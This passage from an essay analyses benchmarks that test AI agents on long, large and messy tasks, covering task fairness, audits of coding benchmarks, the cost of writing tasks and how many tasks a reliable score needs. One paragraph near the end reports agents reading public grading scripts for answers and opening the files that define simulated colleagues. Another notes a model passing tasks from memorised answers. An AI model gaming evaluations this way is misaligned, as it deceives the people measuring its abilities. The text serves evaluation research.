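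The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR reviewed 15 changes, four of which had passed, and found none ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three fell short of the project's documentation standards, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job.

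METR checked that the requests made sense without private knowledge, and a newcomer could learn the standards from the surrounding files. The failures therefore seem to come from the agent not gathering available context. The evidence is thin, though, because METR tested one agent with basic tools, its own staff judged the work, and both projects are mature and have stricter rules than most software needs.

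METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used better judges, four active maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) that attempted problems from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were in general. Averaged over the five models, the score based on the maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points below the automatic one.

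To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the standard. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments from a maintainer and revise, so part of the gap may come from the lack of feedback. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

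### Hundreds of files that disagree

*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) introduced a test of office work that combines scale with mess. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing them. The projects come with nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other or contain requirements that the instructions leave out. The agent must produce work a manager might want, such as a financial model or a board presentation, which is scored against a rubric of yes-or-no checks for how much of it is right.

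Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of checks at launch, but it passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The 3% figure is weak evidence about mess, because compounding alone could produce it. The better models passed about 55% of the checks that depend only on the instructions. If an agent passed every check with that probability and the checks were independent, it would get a perfect score on a six-check task about 3% of the time.

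Better evidence comes from sorting the checks by the number of files an agent must read to pass them. The better models' pass rate fell from about 55% on checks that need no files to about 40% on those that need at least five, and weaker models' rates fell further. Scattered information seems to explain the drop, although checks that draw on many files may be harder in other ways too. The better models also failed about 45% of the checks that need no files, so much of the difficulty must come from something else, such as the analysis or producing a polished document.

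Weaker models tended to miss relevant files, hand in unusable work or hand in nothing. Stronger models more often overlooked a requirement in the instructions or in one of the files. Incorrect analysis and formatting errors remained common in every group of models. Artificial Analysis reports each kind of error as a share of a group's failures, so the share of overlooked requirements can grow simply because the cruder errors have disappeared. The pattern suggests that a messy task mostly measures whether a weak agent can finish at all, and that hidden requirements start to matter once an agent can.

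Some agents also looked at rendered pages of their own documents, which gave them feedback that the task did not. Fable 5 did this about 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 about 12 times, and these two had the highest ratings for presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did it about once every ten tasks.

In real projects, early mistakes can affect later work, but AA-Briefcase leaves out this difficulty. The tasks in a project build on each other, but the agent starts each one without its own earlier work, so a bad analysis in the first week can't spoil its work in the third. On SWE-Milestone, where agents had to build on their own earlier changes, scores fell by more than half.

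By November 2026, the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken Fable 5 and led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which compare models with one another, so it doesn't show whether agents still fail to complete 97% of the tasks.

### Running a company on late and partial information

An AA-Briefcase task ends when the agent hands in its document, whereas *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests an agent that has to live with the results of its decisions. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It uses 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients, and it can query a database of 19 tables. If its cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the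 run ends.

Feedback comes late in this simulation. Advertising and research cost money immediately, but the revenue arrives weeks later, if at all. The agent also never sees how satisfied its customers are, what they would pay or when a competitor will improve its product, so it has to work these out from cancellations, complaints and sales. Meanwhile, customers' tastes drift and the economy rises and falls. Explicit rules produce nearly all the outcomes because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a flaw in an earlier simulation, where an AI model played the supplier and an agent could win it over with unrealistic promises.

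They ran 16 models three times each. The table shows the four best, along with a simple strategy that involves no AI model.

| Strategy or model | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
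| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

Thirteen of the 16 models ended below the starting $1 million even in their best run, and four went bankrupt in every run. The best runs also overstate how well the leading models usually did. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

The fixed rules keep prices constant, concentrate advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjust computing capacity to recent use. These rules barely adapt, yet they beat every model, so an agent needed to find out which prices and customers to choose but could have done well without reacting cleverly to changing conditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because Chen and colleagues chose the best of several versions of the rules after trying them in the simulation, while an agent had to learn about the market as it went. All the agents' runs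 also used the same random seed, so the scores come from a single simulated market.

The better models uncovered more of the hidden information. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent that guessed would put 20% of its spending into that channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than 20%, while three of the weakest models put in less. The two stronger models also made much smaller errors in forecasting their cash four weeks ahead.

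Chen and colleagues changed the simulation to see what made it hard. Removing the competitor made it much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested this way. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model ended with more cash than it started with, and they concluded that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a short-term goal. That conclusion is less certain, because 50 days may be too short for anyone to recover the cost of winning customers. Scoring the fixed rules over 50 days would help settle this.

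Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' own coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, than in a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. They took far fewer turns per simulated day in the coding programs, possibly because these programs instruct the model to behave like a software engineer.

An agent can also distort the evidence it later relies on. For example, a shop that never stocks umbrellas has no record of customers wanting them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) presents SMB Bench, a test in which a buyer's decisions change both the company's cash and the sales figures the buyer sees later.

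### Ambiguous or underspecified

Failing a messy task reveals something about an agent only if a competent person could have completed it. Suppose the bookkeeper's next job is to remove inactive suppliers from a list, and a policy document in the shared folder defines "inactive" as two years without an order. The request is ambiguous, but anyone who checks the folder can resolve it. If there were no such document and the answer key used 18 months, the task would be underspecified, and a careful person would fail it as often as a careless one.

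In an office, the bookkeeper would ask. If the agent in a test has nobody to ask, the test's author has to put the answer somewhere in the material or accept any reasonable interpretation that the agent states.

A task author can distinguish ambiguity from underspecification by having several competent people do the task independently, with exactly the material the agent gets. The author then runs the verifier (the program, rubric or person that decides whether an answer is correct) on their results.

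| The people's answers | The verifier | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Accepts them | The material resolves the ambiguity, and the task is fair |
| Agree | Rejects them | The verifier is wrong or checks for something that the material doesn't contain |
| Differ | Accepts them all | The task has several good answers, and the verifier recognises them |
| Differ | Accepts only some | The task is underspecified, or some people made mistakes |

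To interpret the last row, someone has to read the answers and the reasons behind them. The task may still be fair if one person misread the policy document, but it isn't fair if everyone read everything and chose different cut-off dates.

Who counts as competent also matters, because METR's contractors were far slower than a project's maintainers at the same small jobs. The people tested should be as new to the material as the agent is, but they need enough time to learn the material's conventions.

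Testing a task on a handful of people can also give the wrong result. If half of all competent people would pass, three of them will all fail one time in eight, and the author may discard a fair task. If only one in ten would pass, at least one of three will still succeed 27% of the time, and the author may keep an unfair task. Requiring everyone to pass would be too strict, since METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had adopted. It is better to measure the agent against the share of people who pass, as METR did when it counted 68% as full marks.

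### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI has come closest to applying this test to whole benchmarks, although its engineers judged the tasks instead of solving them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code, and hidden tests decide whether its fix is correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

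In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, load a function named get_annotation, but the problem description never mentions that name. A correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had repaired three faults, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

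The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that couldn't guess or remember the missing details would therefore score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish better models.

Some models solved faulty problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Underspecified tasks therefore reward memorisation, since an agent without prior knowledge has no way to know the unstated requirements.

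METR found far fewer wrong rejections in the same benchmark. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, concentrating on problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR checked whether particular failed changes were correct. A model can write a bad fix even for a badly tested problem. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a much higher rate.

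In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. AI agents that could run the tests, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. The agents could also read the project's code, so that they could tell real underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so lax that unfinished work could pass.

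Models can still pass many of these broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, yet the best reached 80.3%. The engineers named lax tests, which make a task easier than it should be, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. But that leaves about 25% with other faults, and if all of those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, whether by inferring the missing detail, by luck or from memory. The engineers saw the tests and the reference solution before they judged a task, so they knew which details the description left out. Having other engineers solve a sample without that information would show how many of the tasks a competent person can't solve.

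OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks people use. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better than they are. The July audit makes it less likely that this motive is the whole explanation, because OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation.

The faults in SWE-Bench Pro may also explain why larger token budgets barely helped on it in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment. If many of the remaining failures came from requirements missing from the material, more work would not have helped the agents find those requirements.

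## Who can write such tasks, and who can check them

Premise 3 is that ordinary professionals can write long, large and messy tasks and check the answers. If they can, test authors no longer have to compete for the few chemists and mathematicians who can still write questions that AI systems get wrong, because any office has people who know which jobs are fiddly. But writing a task and checking the answers take different skills.

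### A task with 120 receipts

Suppose an accountant wants to test agents on an expenses claim. She fills a folder with 120 receipts from a sales team's trips, the company's expenses policy and an email from the finance director. The policy caps hotel rooms at $180 a night, but the director raises the cap to $210 from 1 April in the email, and no other file mentions the change. The agent has to produce a spreadsheet with the amount to repay for each receipt.

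A trainee could do every step of this task, but an agent that gets each receipt right 99.5% of the time has about a 55% chance (0.995¹²⁰) of getting all 120 right. That assumes it has read the email with the new hotel cap. If it finds the email only four times in five, its chance drops to 44%, because using the old cap makes a whole group of hotel bills wrong.

The accountant also needs an answer key. If she too is right 99.5% of the time, her key will have at least one error 45% of the time. When it does, an agent that makes no mistakes will fail.

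A second accountant can prevent this by doing the whole task from the folder, without seeing the key. A program then compares the two spreadsheets, which should differ on one or two of the 120 receipts. The accountants look at those receipts together and agree on the amounts. An error stays in the key only if both accountants made the same mistake. If they make mistakes independently, the chance of that is at most 1 in 40,000 for each receipt, or 0.3% for the whole key.

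People often misunderstand instructions in the same way. Suppose a hotel bill covers the nights of 31 March and 1 April. If both accountants apply the new cap to the whole bill out of habit, their spreadsheets will agree and nobody will notice that the instructions leave this case open. If they treat the bill differently, they will discover the gap, and the author can add a rule or accept either amount.

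The task takes 22 hours if the author needs two days to prepare the folder and the key, the second accountant spends two minutes on each receipt, and both need an hour to settle their differences. At $50 an hour, the least that METR pays its programmers, it costs $1,100. A program could generate the receipts and would have the right amounts from the start, which would remove slips from the key, but somebody would still have to notice the bill that straddles the two months.

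### Everyday tasks by non-specialists

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real trial of premise 3. It presents 100 personal errands, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill. The work started from about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. A program grouped similar requests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a short scenario for each of 233 groups. Software developers then turned scenarios into tasks and invented the files that such a user's computer might hold. A typical task has 188 files, some out of date.

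Two people accept or reject the files for each task, and two senior reviewers must both accept the finished task. Reviewers drop a task for good after more than three rejections, so developers can't keep resubmitting it until it passes. This is unusually thorough. Of the 26 other benchmarks Koc and colleagues looked at, only seven report that at least two people checked every task.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on only 48.8% of tasks. The harness made little difference on average, with mean scores ranging from 42.9% to 45.2% across five harnesses, compared with 18.8% to 62.5% across twelve models.

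People without specialist training can write tasks that the best models fail more than a third of the time. However, the task writers were developers who could build a simulated workspace, not ordinary office workers, and Parsewave, a company that makes training tasks for AI laboratories, supplied the review process.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the marking. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private party that evening. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because they didn't name the files that settled the budget and the timing, which the task required. An attempt that recommended a closed restaurant would have received the same fail.

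Whether agents met this requirement also depended on the harness. GPT-6.1 Sol left out the sources in eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The task's 28.6% pass rate therefore mostly measures whether agents list their sources, and hardly measures whether they can sort out conflicting records.

Ordinary professionals can also contribute just by supplying requests from their jobs, as they did for the 100 office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. The paper reports that the benchmark's team adapted these requests to protect privacy and that the tasks take a person 2.32 hours on average. The office part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) relies less on practitioners. Its makers wrote 30 of its 50 tasks by starting from the abilities they wanted to test, and the other 20 by expanding simplified office workflows.

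### A broken project with hidden tests

Other authors could copy the method in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Tencent and several universities. The team starts from a realistic problem, such as extracting tables from scanned documents, builds a complete software project meant to solve it, and breaks the project on purpose. The agent gets the broken project, an instruction and a command line, and has to find and repair the faults.

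The team also writes a reference solution and a hidden verifier. The agent can see a few simple checks, mostly of file formats, but most of the credit comes from hidden checks that generate harder inputs. For the scanned tables, these inputs might include rotated pages or missing values. An agent that adjusts the program until the visible examples work will therefore score badly. The team accepts a task only after the reference solution scores 100% on the hidden checks.

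The reference solution shows that the verifier will accept at least one answer, but not that a competent person could find one from the instruction alone.

In the last step, Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model, on the draft tasks with a 90-minute limit. They changed the tasks until they were hard for the model but still possible in principle. They produced 120 candidates, of which 46 ended up in the benchmark.

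The resulting tasks were hard for other models too. Grok 4.5, the strongest of 17 models, passed 13 tasks (28.3%), and the average pass rate was 6.4%. A pass required at least 95% of the available credit.

### What tuning against one model selects for

Authors who adjust tasks until a model fails may end up collecting that model's peculiar weaknesses. This doesn't seem to have happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 6.5% of the tasks, about the average, and tied for fourth place. But 6.5% is only three tasks, so the evidence is weak.

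The tuning more clearly selects for slowness. A model can fail a 90-minute trial because it can't do the task or because it needs two hours. Across all the models, 79% of unsuccessful runs hit the time limit with the agent still working. When the team later allowed three hours, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 of 47 tasks, compared with 7 of 46 in the first study, and nearly all the tasks were the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro's successful runs typically took 141 minutes, so most of them would have failed under the old limit. Some of the gain may come from repairs to faulty tasks between the two studies.

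Tuning tasks for difficulty also raises the share that are faulty. Suppose five of 100 drafts are broken and impossible to pass, and the trial model passes 60 of the other 95. An author who keeps only the failures has 40 tasks, five of them broken, so the broken share has risen from 5% to 12.5%. Running the reference solution reveals faults that would cause every answer to be rejected, but not an instruction that omits something the hidden tests require. Audits like those of the SWE-bench tests are therefore most necessary for tasks that authors have filtered by difficulty.

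As with Humanity's Last Exam, low scores at launch result partly from this selection. In the receipts task, the accountant could instead choose how many receipts to include and where to hide the email before any model tries the task. Any difficulty would then come from a design she can explain, though the task might turn out to be easy.

### Tasks that a program writes

Building projects by hand is slow. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 46 original tasks and adds 31, 30 of them made by a largely automatic process. The process starts with a working piece of scientific or engineering software, such as one that simulates how sound travels through a room. A program runs the software in scenarios with different settings and records the results. The agent sees six of these scenarios and has to write a program that reproduces the software's behaviour in three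 it hasn't seen.

As in MirrorCode, the original software provides the answer key, but here the agent can't run it and has to infer the rules from the six examples.

The team checked each task in three ways. The reference solution had to score full marks on all the hidden cases, and the starting files had to leave real work to do. DeepSeek V4 Pro compared each instruction with its verifier to see whether the instruction gave the agent enough information.

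GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%), the most of any of the 15 models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32, and no other model passed more than 17.

| Tasks in version 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra passed | GPT-5.6 Sol passed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 automatically built reconstruction tasks | 24 (80%) | 18 (60%) |
| 47 others, mostly hand-built | 13 (28%) | 14 (30%) |

The new tasks, which were cheap to make, were much easier for the strongest models than the older ones, and GPT-6 Astra may soon saturate them. One reason may be that the team had tuned the older tasks against a model, while none of the three checks on the new tasks measures difficulty. Another is that the new tasks specify exactly what the agent's program should output, so the agent can test its program against the examples. In this study, premise 3, that tasks can be made cheaply, therefore conflicted with premise 4, which requires them to stay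 hard.

The hand-built tasks may also require specialist knowledge. AI researchers wrote them, but many concern climate data, medical scans or structural biology. Averaged over all models, agents earned 73% of the credit on tasks about computer systems but only 30% on scientific computing. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sustained debugging, but a lack of scientific knowledge would produce a similar pattern, and they didn't separate the two.

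### Length added to specialist work

Other teams combine length with specialist knowledge, and one of them rejects the idea behind premise 3. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents' Last Exam* that their tasks "cannot be crowdsourced from lay workers". More than 250 experts in 55 fields contributed projects from their own work that each took days or weeks. Reviewers screen the submissions, engineers turn them into tasks that an agent can run, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer, the strictness of the scoring and whether the agent gets enough context. Of 1,490 tasks, 323 were still waiting for the committee's check.

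The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Sun and colleagues want tasks that represent professions such as architecture and manufacturing, where only a practitioner knows which software people use and what a finished job looks like. Premise 3 requires only that less specialised work, such as expenses claims, can also produce hard tasks, though an accountant is still the expert on those claims.

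The results are harder to interpret as evidence about length. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 24.0%, passing 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and found that in about three quarters of them it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. They take this as a sign that the agent lacked knowledge of the field. If they are right, the exam is hard largely because it is specialised, as Humanity's Last Exam was.

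*APEX-Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much work such tests take to build. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, which supply the material for 480 tasks. If a team has four members, each project takes 160 to 320 hours, or about 11 to 22 hours per task before anyone writes the task itself. TechInformed reports that experts estimated the average task at 1.8 hours of work. The professionals would then have spent at least six hours preparing for every hour of work in the test.

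SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI, hired task writers from the training-data industry for its GDPx test, published on 2 November 2026. The test covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article, fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies prepared the tasks. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files.

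Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, all eleven fields count equally, although some use pass-or-fail scoring and others give partial credit. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6 Astra leads when the three affected fields are left out.

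If every model scores zero, the work may be beyond them or the checks may be rejecting good answers. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, which gives some protection against the second problem. But companies that sell training data benefit when AI developers believe their models lack it. Knowing what share of practising lawyers pass the same tasks under the same checks would help show which explanation is right.

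| Benchmark | Who wrote the tasks | What supports the answer key | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | Software developers, from scenarios by an AI model | Four reviewers, plus trial runs by two AI models | 62.5% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | AI researchers | A reference solution with full marks | 28.3% |
| Version 2.0, new reconstruction tasks | Largely a program | The original software, plus an AI model's review | 80% |
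| Agents' Last Exam | Experts, from their own projects | Engineers' trial runs and a committee of experts | 24.0% |
| GDPx | Sellers of training data | The publisher's quality checks | 12% |

The scores follow different rules and come from different models, so the ranking by difficulty is only rough. But none of the five benchmarks in the table came from ordinary professionals working alone. Where people without specialist knowledge wrote the tasks, they were programmers. Bankers, lawyers and other practitioners can supply realistic work, which engineers then turn into tasks that an agent can run and a program can score.

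### Why checking can take more skill than writing

Whoever writes a task needs to know one good answer, but whoever checks it has to recognise all the good answers and reject bad ones that look similar. Suppose an accountant writes a task that includes a receipt in Swiss francs. The accountant converts it to dollars at the central bank's rate for the day, while an agent uses the rate on the card statement and gets a result 80 cents higher. A verifier that requires an exact match will fail the agent. One that allows a difference of a dollar will pass it, but will also pass an agent that misread the cents. Deciding whether the card rate is acceptable requires knowing the company's practice and perhaps tax law, which the accountant didn't need to know in order to write the task.

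Authors can avoid such problems by choosing tasks with an exact answer. Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because nobody could check the result objectively. They prefer to have the agent recreate an existing game, so that a program can compare its maps and characters with the original. The reconstruction tasks and MirrorCode take the same approach. Exact answers make checking easy but remove much of the mess, because the agent no longer has to work out what the client wants. Relying more on automatic checks therefore makes a test less like the office work that motivated it.

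The alternative is to have people or AI models judge the answers. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, with tasks built from the work of people who had 14 years' experience on average. Experts then compared answers from models and people without knowing which was which, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. But on a sample of these tasks, the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO.

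ShellBench uses an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Koc and colleagues had people judge a sample of 278 criteria without seeing the model's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 89.9%. People confirmed 186 of the 198 passes but only 64 of the 80 fails. One fail in five was therefore a mistake, and one failed criterion is enough to fail a whole attempt. The model also graded 40 answers several times each, and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

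It is unclear how much these errors distort the final scores. Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict, so its error rates don't apply to the whole test, and nobody checked verdicts on complete answers. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models being tested, and it took part in the trial runs that reviewers used to assess difficulty. Using a judge from a different company would remove the doubt this overlap creates.

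A criterion can also fail to measure what its label suggests. More than half of ShellBench's criteria concern safety, meaning that the agent should avoid harmful or forbidden steps. In one task, an agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not mention the entry in its reply, which is a sensible test of discretion. In another, the plan must keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of attempts failed this criterion. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails, so the failure rate partly reflects incomplete answers.

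Checks must also withstand agents that look for shortcuts. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company in which agents do tasks such as screening job applications against requirements that colleagues, also AI models, discuss in a chat. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that some agents with access to a command line took the answers from the public grading scripts. Others read the files that define the simulated colleagues instead of asking them. The researchers then blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files. The accountant could design an excellent expenses task without anticipating these shortcuts.

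Premise 3 therefore holds better for writing tasks than for checking them. An ordinary professional can describe a realistic job and produce one good answer, and a colleague can catch most mistakes. But deciding which other answers are acceptable takes an experienced practitioner, and building a verifier that agents can't fool takes a programmer. These people still outnumber the specialists who can stump an AI system with a single question, but needing them makes the tasks more expensive than the premise suggests.

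### Tests that no person has taken

The simplest way to confirm that a task is possible is to have somebody do it, but the review steps for ShellBench and both versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench don't include this. ShellBench's reviewers judge whether a task is fair. Any task that a model passes is clearly possible, but for ShellBench tasks that no model has passed, the reviewers' opinion is the only evidence. In Agents' Last Exam, an expert has at least completed the original project, though perhaps with help from colleagues and clients that the agent can't ask.

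The 28.6% on the dinner task is hard to interpret without a human pass rate to compare it with, since people might forget to name their sources nearly as often. Nobody knows whether a skilled engineer could repair one of the projects in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench within the three hours that agents get.

Having people attempt every task would be expensive but not prohibitive. With three people per task, a test of 100 four-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at $50 an hour. Three attempts are too few to measure the pass rate for each task, but all 300 would give a good estimate for the whole test and reveal many tasks with faulty checks.

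### How much a score on 20 tasks can tell

Tests of this kind tend to be small because each task takes so much work. Suppose an agent completes six of 20 tasks, or 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate on such work runs from about 10% to 50%.

With 46 tasks, Grok 4.5's score of 28.3% has a margin of error of about 13 points. An agent that fails all 38 of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam could still have a true success rate of up to about 8%. Some agents passed one of the 38, scoring 2.6%, but a difference of one task is almost no evidence of which agent is better.

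Koc and colleagues ran most models 45 times on each of their 100 tasks, which removes most of the luck in individual runs but not the luck in which tasks the test includes. The gap of 1.1 points between the three leading models is therefore too small to show which is best at everyday errands in general. Comparisons between models are more precise than their separate scores because all the models face the same tasks, but that precision still depends on the number of tasks.

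To measure a success rate of 30% to within five percentage points, an author needs about 320 tasks. If each takes 22 hours, as in the receipts example, that is about 7,000 hours, or more than three years' work for one person. Giving credit for each receipt yields more information per task, but the 120 receipts are not 120 independent observations, because an agent that misses the finance director's email gets many of the hotel bills wrong.

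## Endurance and bookkeeping, and whether they matter

Premise 5 is that failing a long, large or messy task shows that the agent lacks something that matters. Whether that is true depends on why the agent fails. It may be poor at bookkeeping, which means keeping complete and correct track of many items, none of which is hard by itself. It may lack endurance, so that it does worse at a late stage of a run than it would if it started fresh at that stage. Or it may lack judgement, so that it fails some stage no matter when in the run that stage comes.

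### Three agents with the same score

Suppose a task has 20 stages that must all succeed, and three agents each complete it about a third of the time.

| Agent's weakness | Success at each of stages 1 to 10 | Success at each of stages 11 to 20 | Late stages started fresh | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 95% | 95% | 95% | 36% |
| Endurance | 100% | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| Judgement | 100% | 100%, but 36% at stage 14 | Stage 14 still at 36% | 36% |

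The last column does not distinguish the three agents. Starting each one fresh at the late stages reveals which agent lacks endurance, because its success there rises from 90% to 100%. Its horizon residual, which compares success in full runs with a prediction from separate stages, is about 1.05, while the other two have residuals of zero.

Repeated runs help distinguish slips from a lack of judgement. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, describes agents that get 90 parts of a task right and miss five. If the misses are slips, they will vary from run to run, and only about one pair of runs in four will share a missed part. If the same five parts fail in every run, something about them is hard for the agent, but the task itself may also be at fault. Bercovich finds it suspicious when several failed runs arrive at the same wrong answer. A competent person should therefore attempt those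 parts before anyone blames the agent's judgement.

### The case against clerical difficulty

The main objection to premise 5 is that bookkeeping and endurance have little to do with the ability a test claims to measure. Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench since August 2025, makes this case in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. He objects to what he calls clerical difficulty, where an agent may fail a task because, for example, it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number. He agrees that models should get formats right, but considers this a different ability from the one Terminal-Bench sets out to measure. He also dislikes tasks that ask for many small deliverables, and argues that adding more of the same makes a task harder without making it better. In his view, real difficulty is conceptual, such as finding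 an approach or working out why something broke.

Terminal-Bench's rules only partly support Bercovich. According to the passage he quotes from the rubric for version 3.0, a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. That would rule out the expenses claim with 120 receipts, however many agents failed it. But the project welcomes long tasks. In its call for contributions to version 3.0, it asks for work that people get paid to do, and suggests multi-day jobs and environments with many services and databases as ways to make tasks challenging. Bercovich is also a co-author of *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of very long programming projects. In *Good Benchmarks*, he distinguishes tasks that merely string many small ones together from tasks meant to test how well the parts are coordinated.

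This line is hard to draw even for the task he is proudest of. The agent has to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer without anyone clicking through the installer. It must write a file with dozens of settings to suppress every window that could wait for an answer, and missing one ends the attempt. Working out how to install the system this way takes ingenuity, but filling in every setting is bookkeeping.

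Test theory offers a more general way to think about the objection. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can lack construct validity, meaning that its scores don't properly reflect the ability it is meant to measure. The test may leave out part of that ability, or its scores may also depend on something else, a problem he called construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics exam in difficult English, for example, penalises pupils who calculate well but read poorly.

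Whether a slip is irrelevant therefore depends on what the test is meant to show. A stray dollar sign is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a hard engineering problem. But an employer who wants an agent to do a bookkeeper's job needs to know about such slips, and a test that gave no opportunity to make them would leave out part of the job. The objection holds when an author uses a long clerical task to draw conclusions about reasoning, but not when the conclusions are about clerical work.

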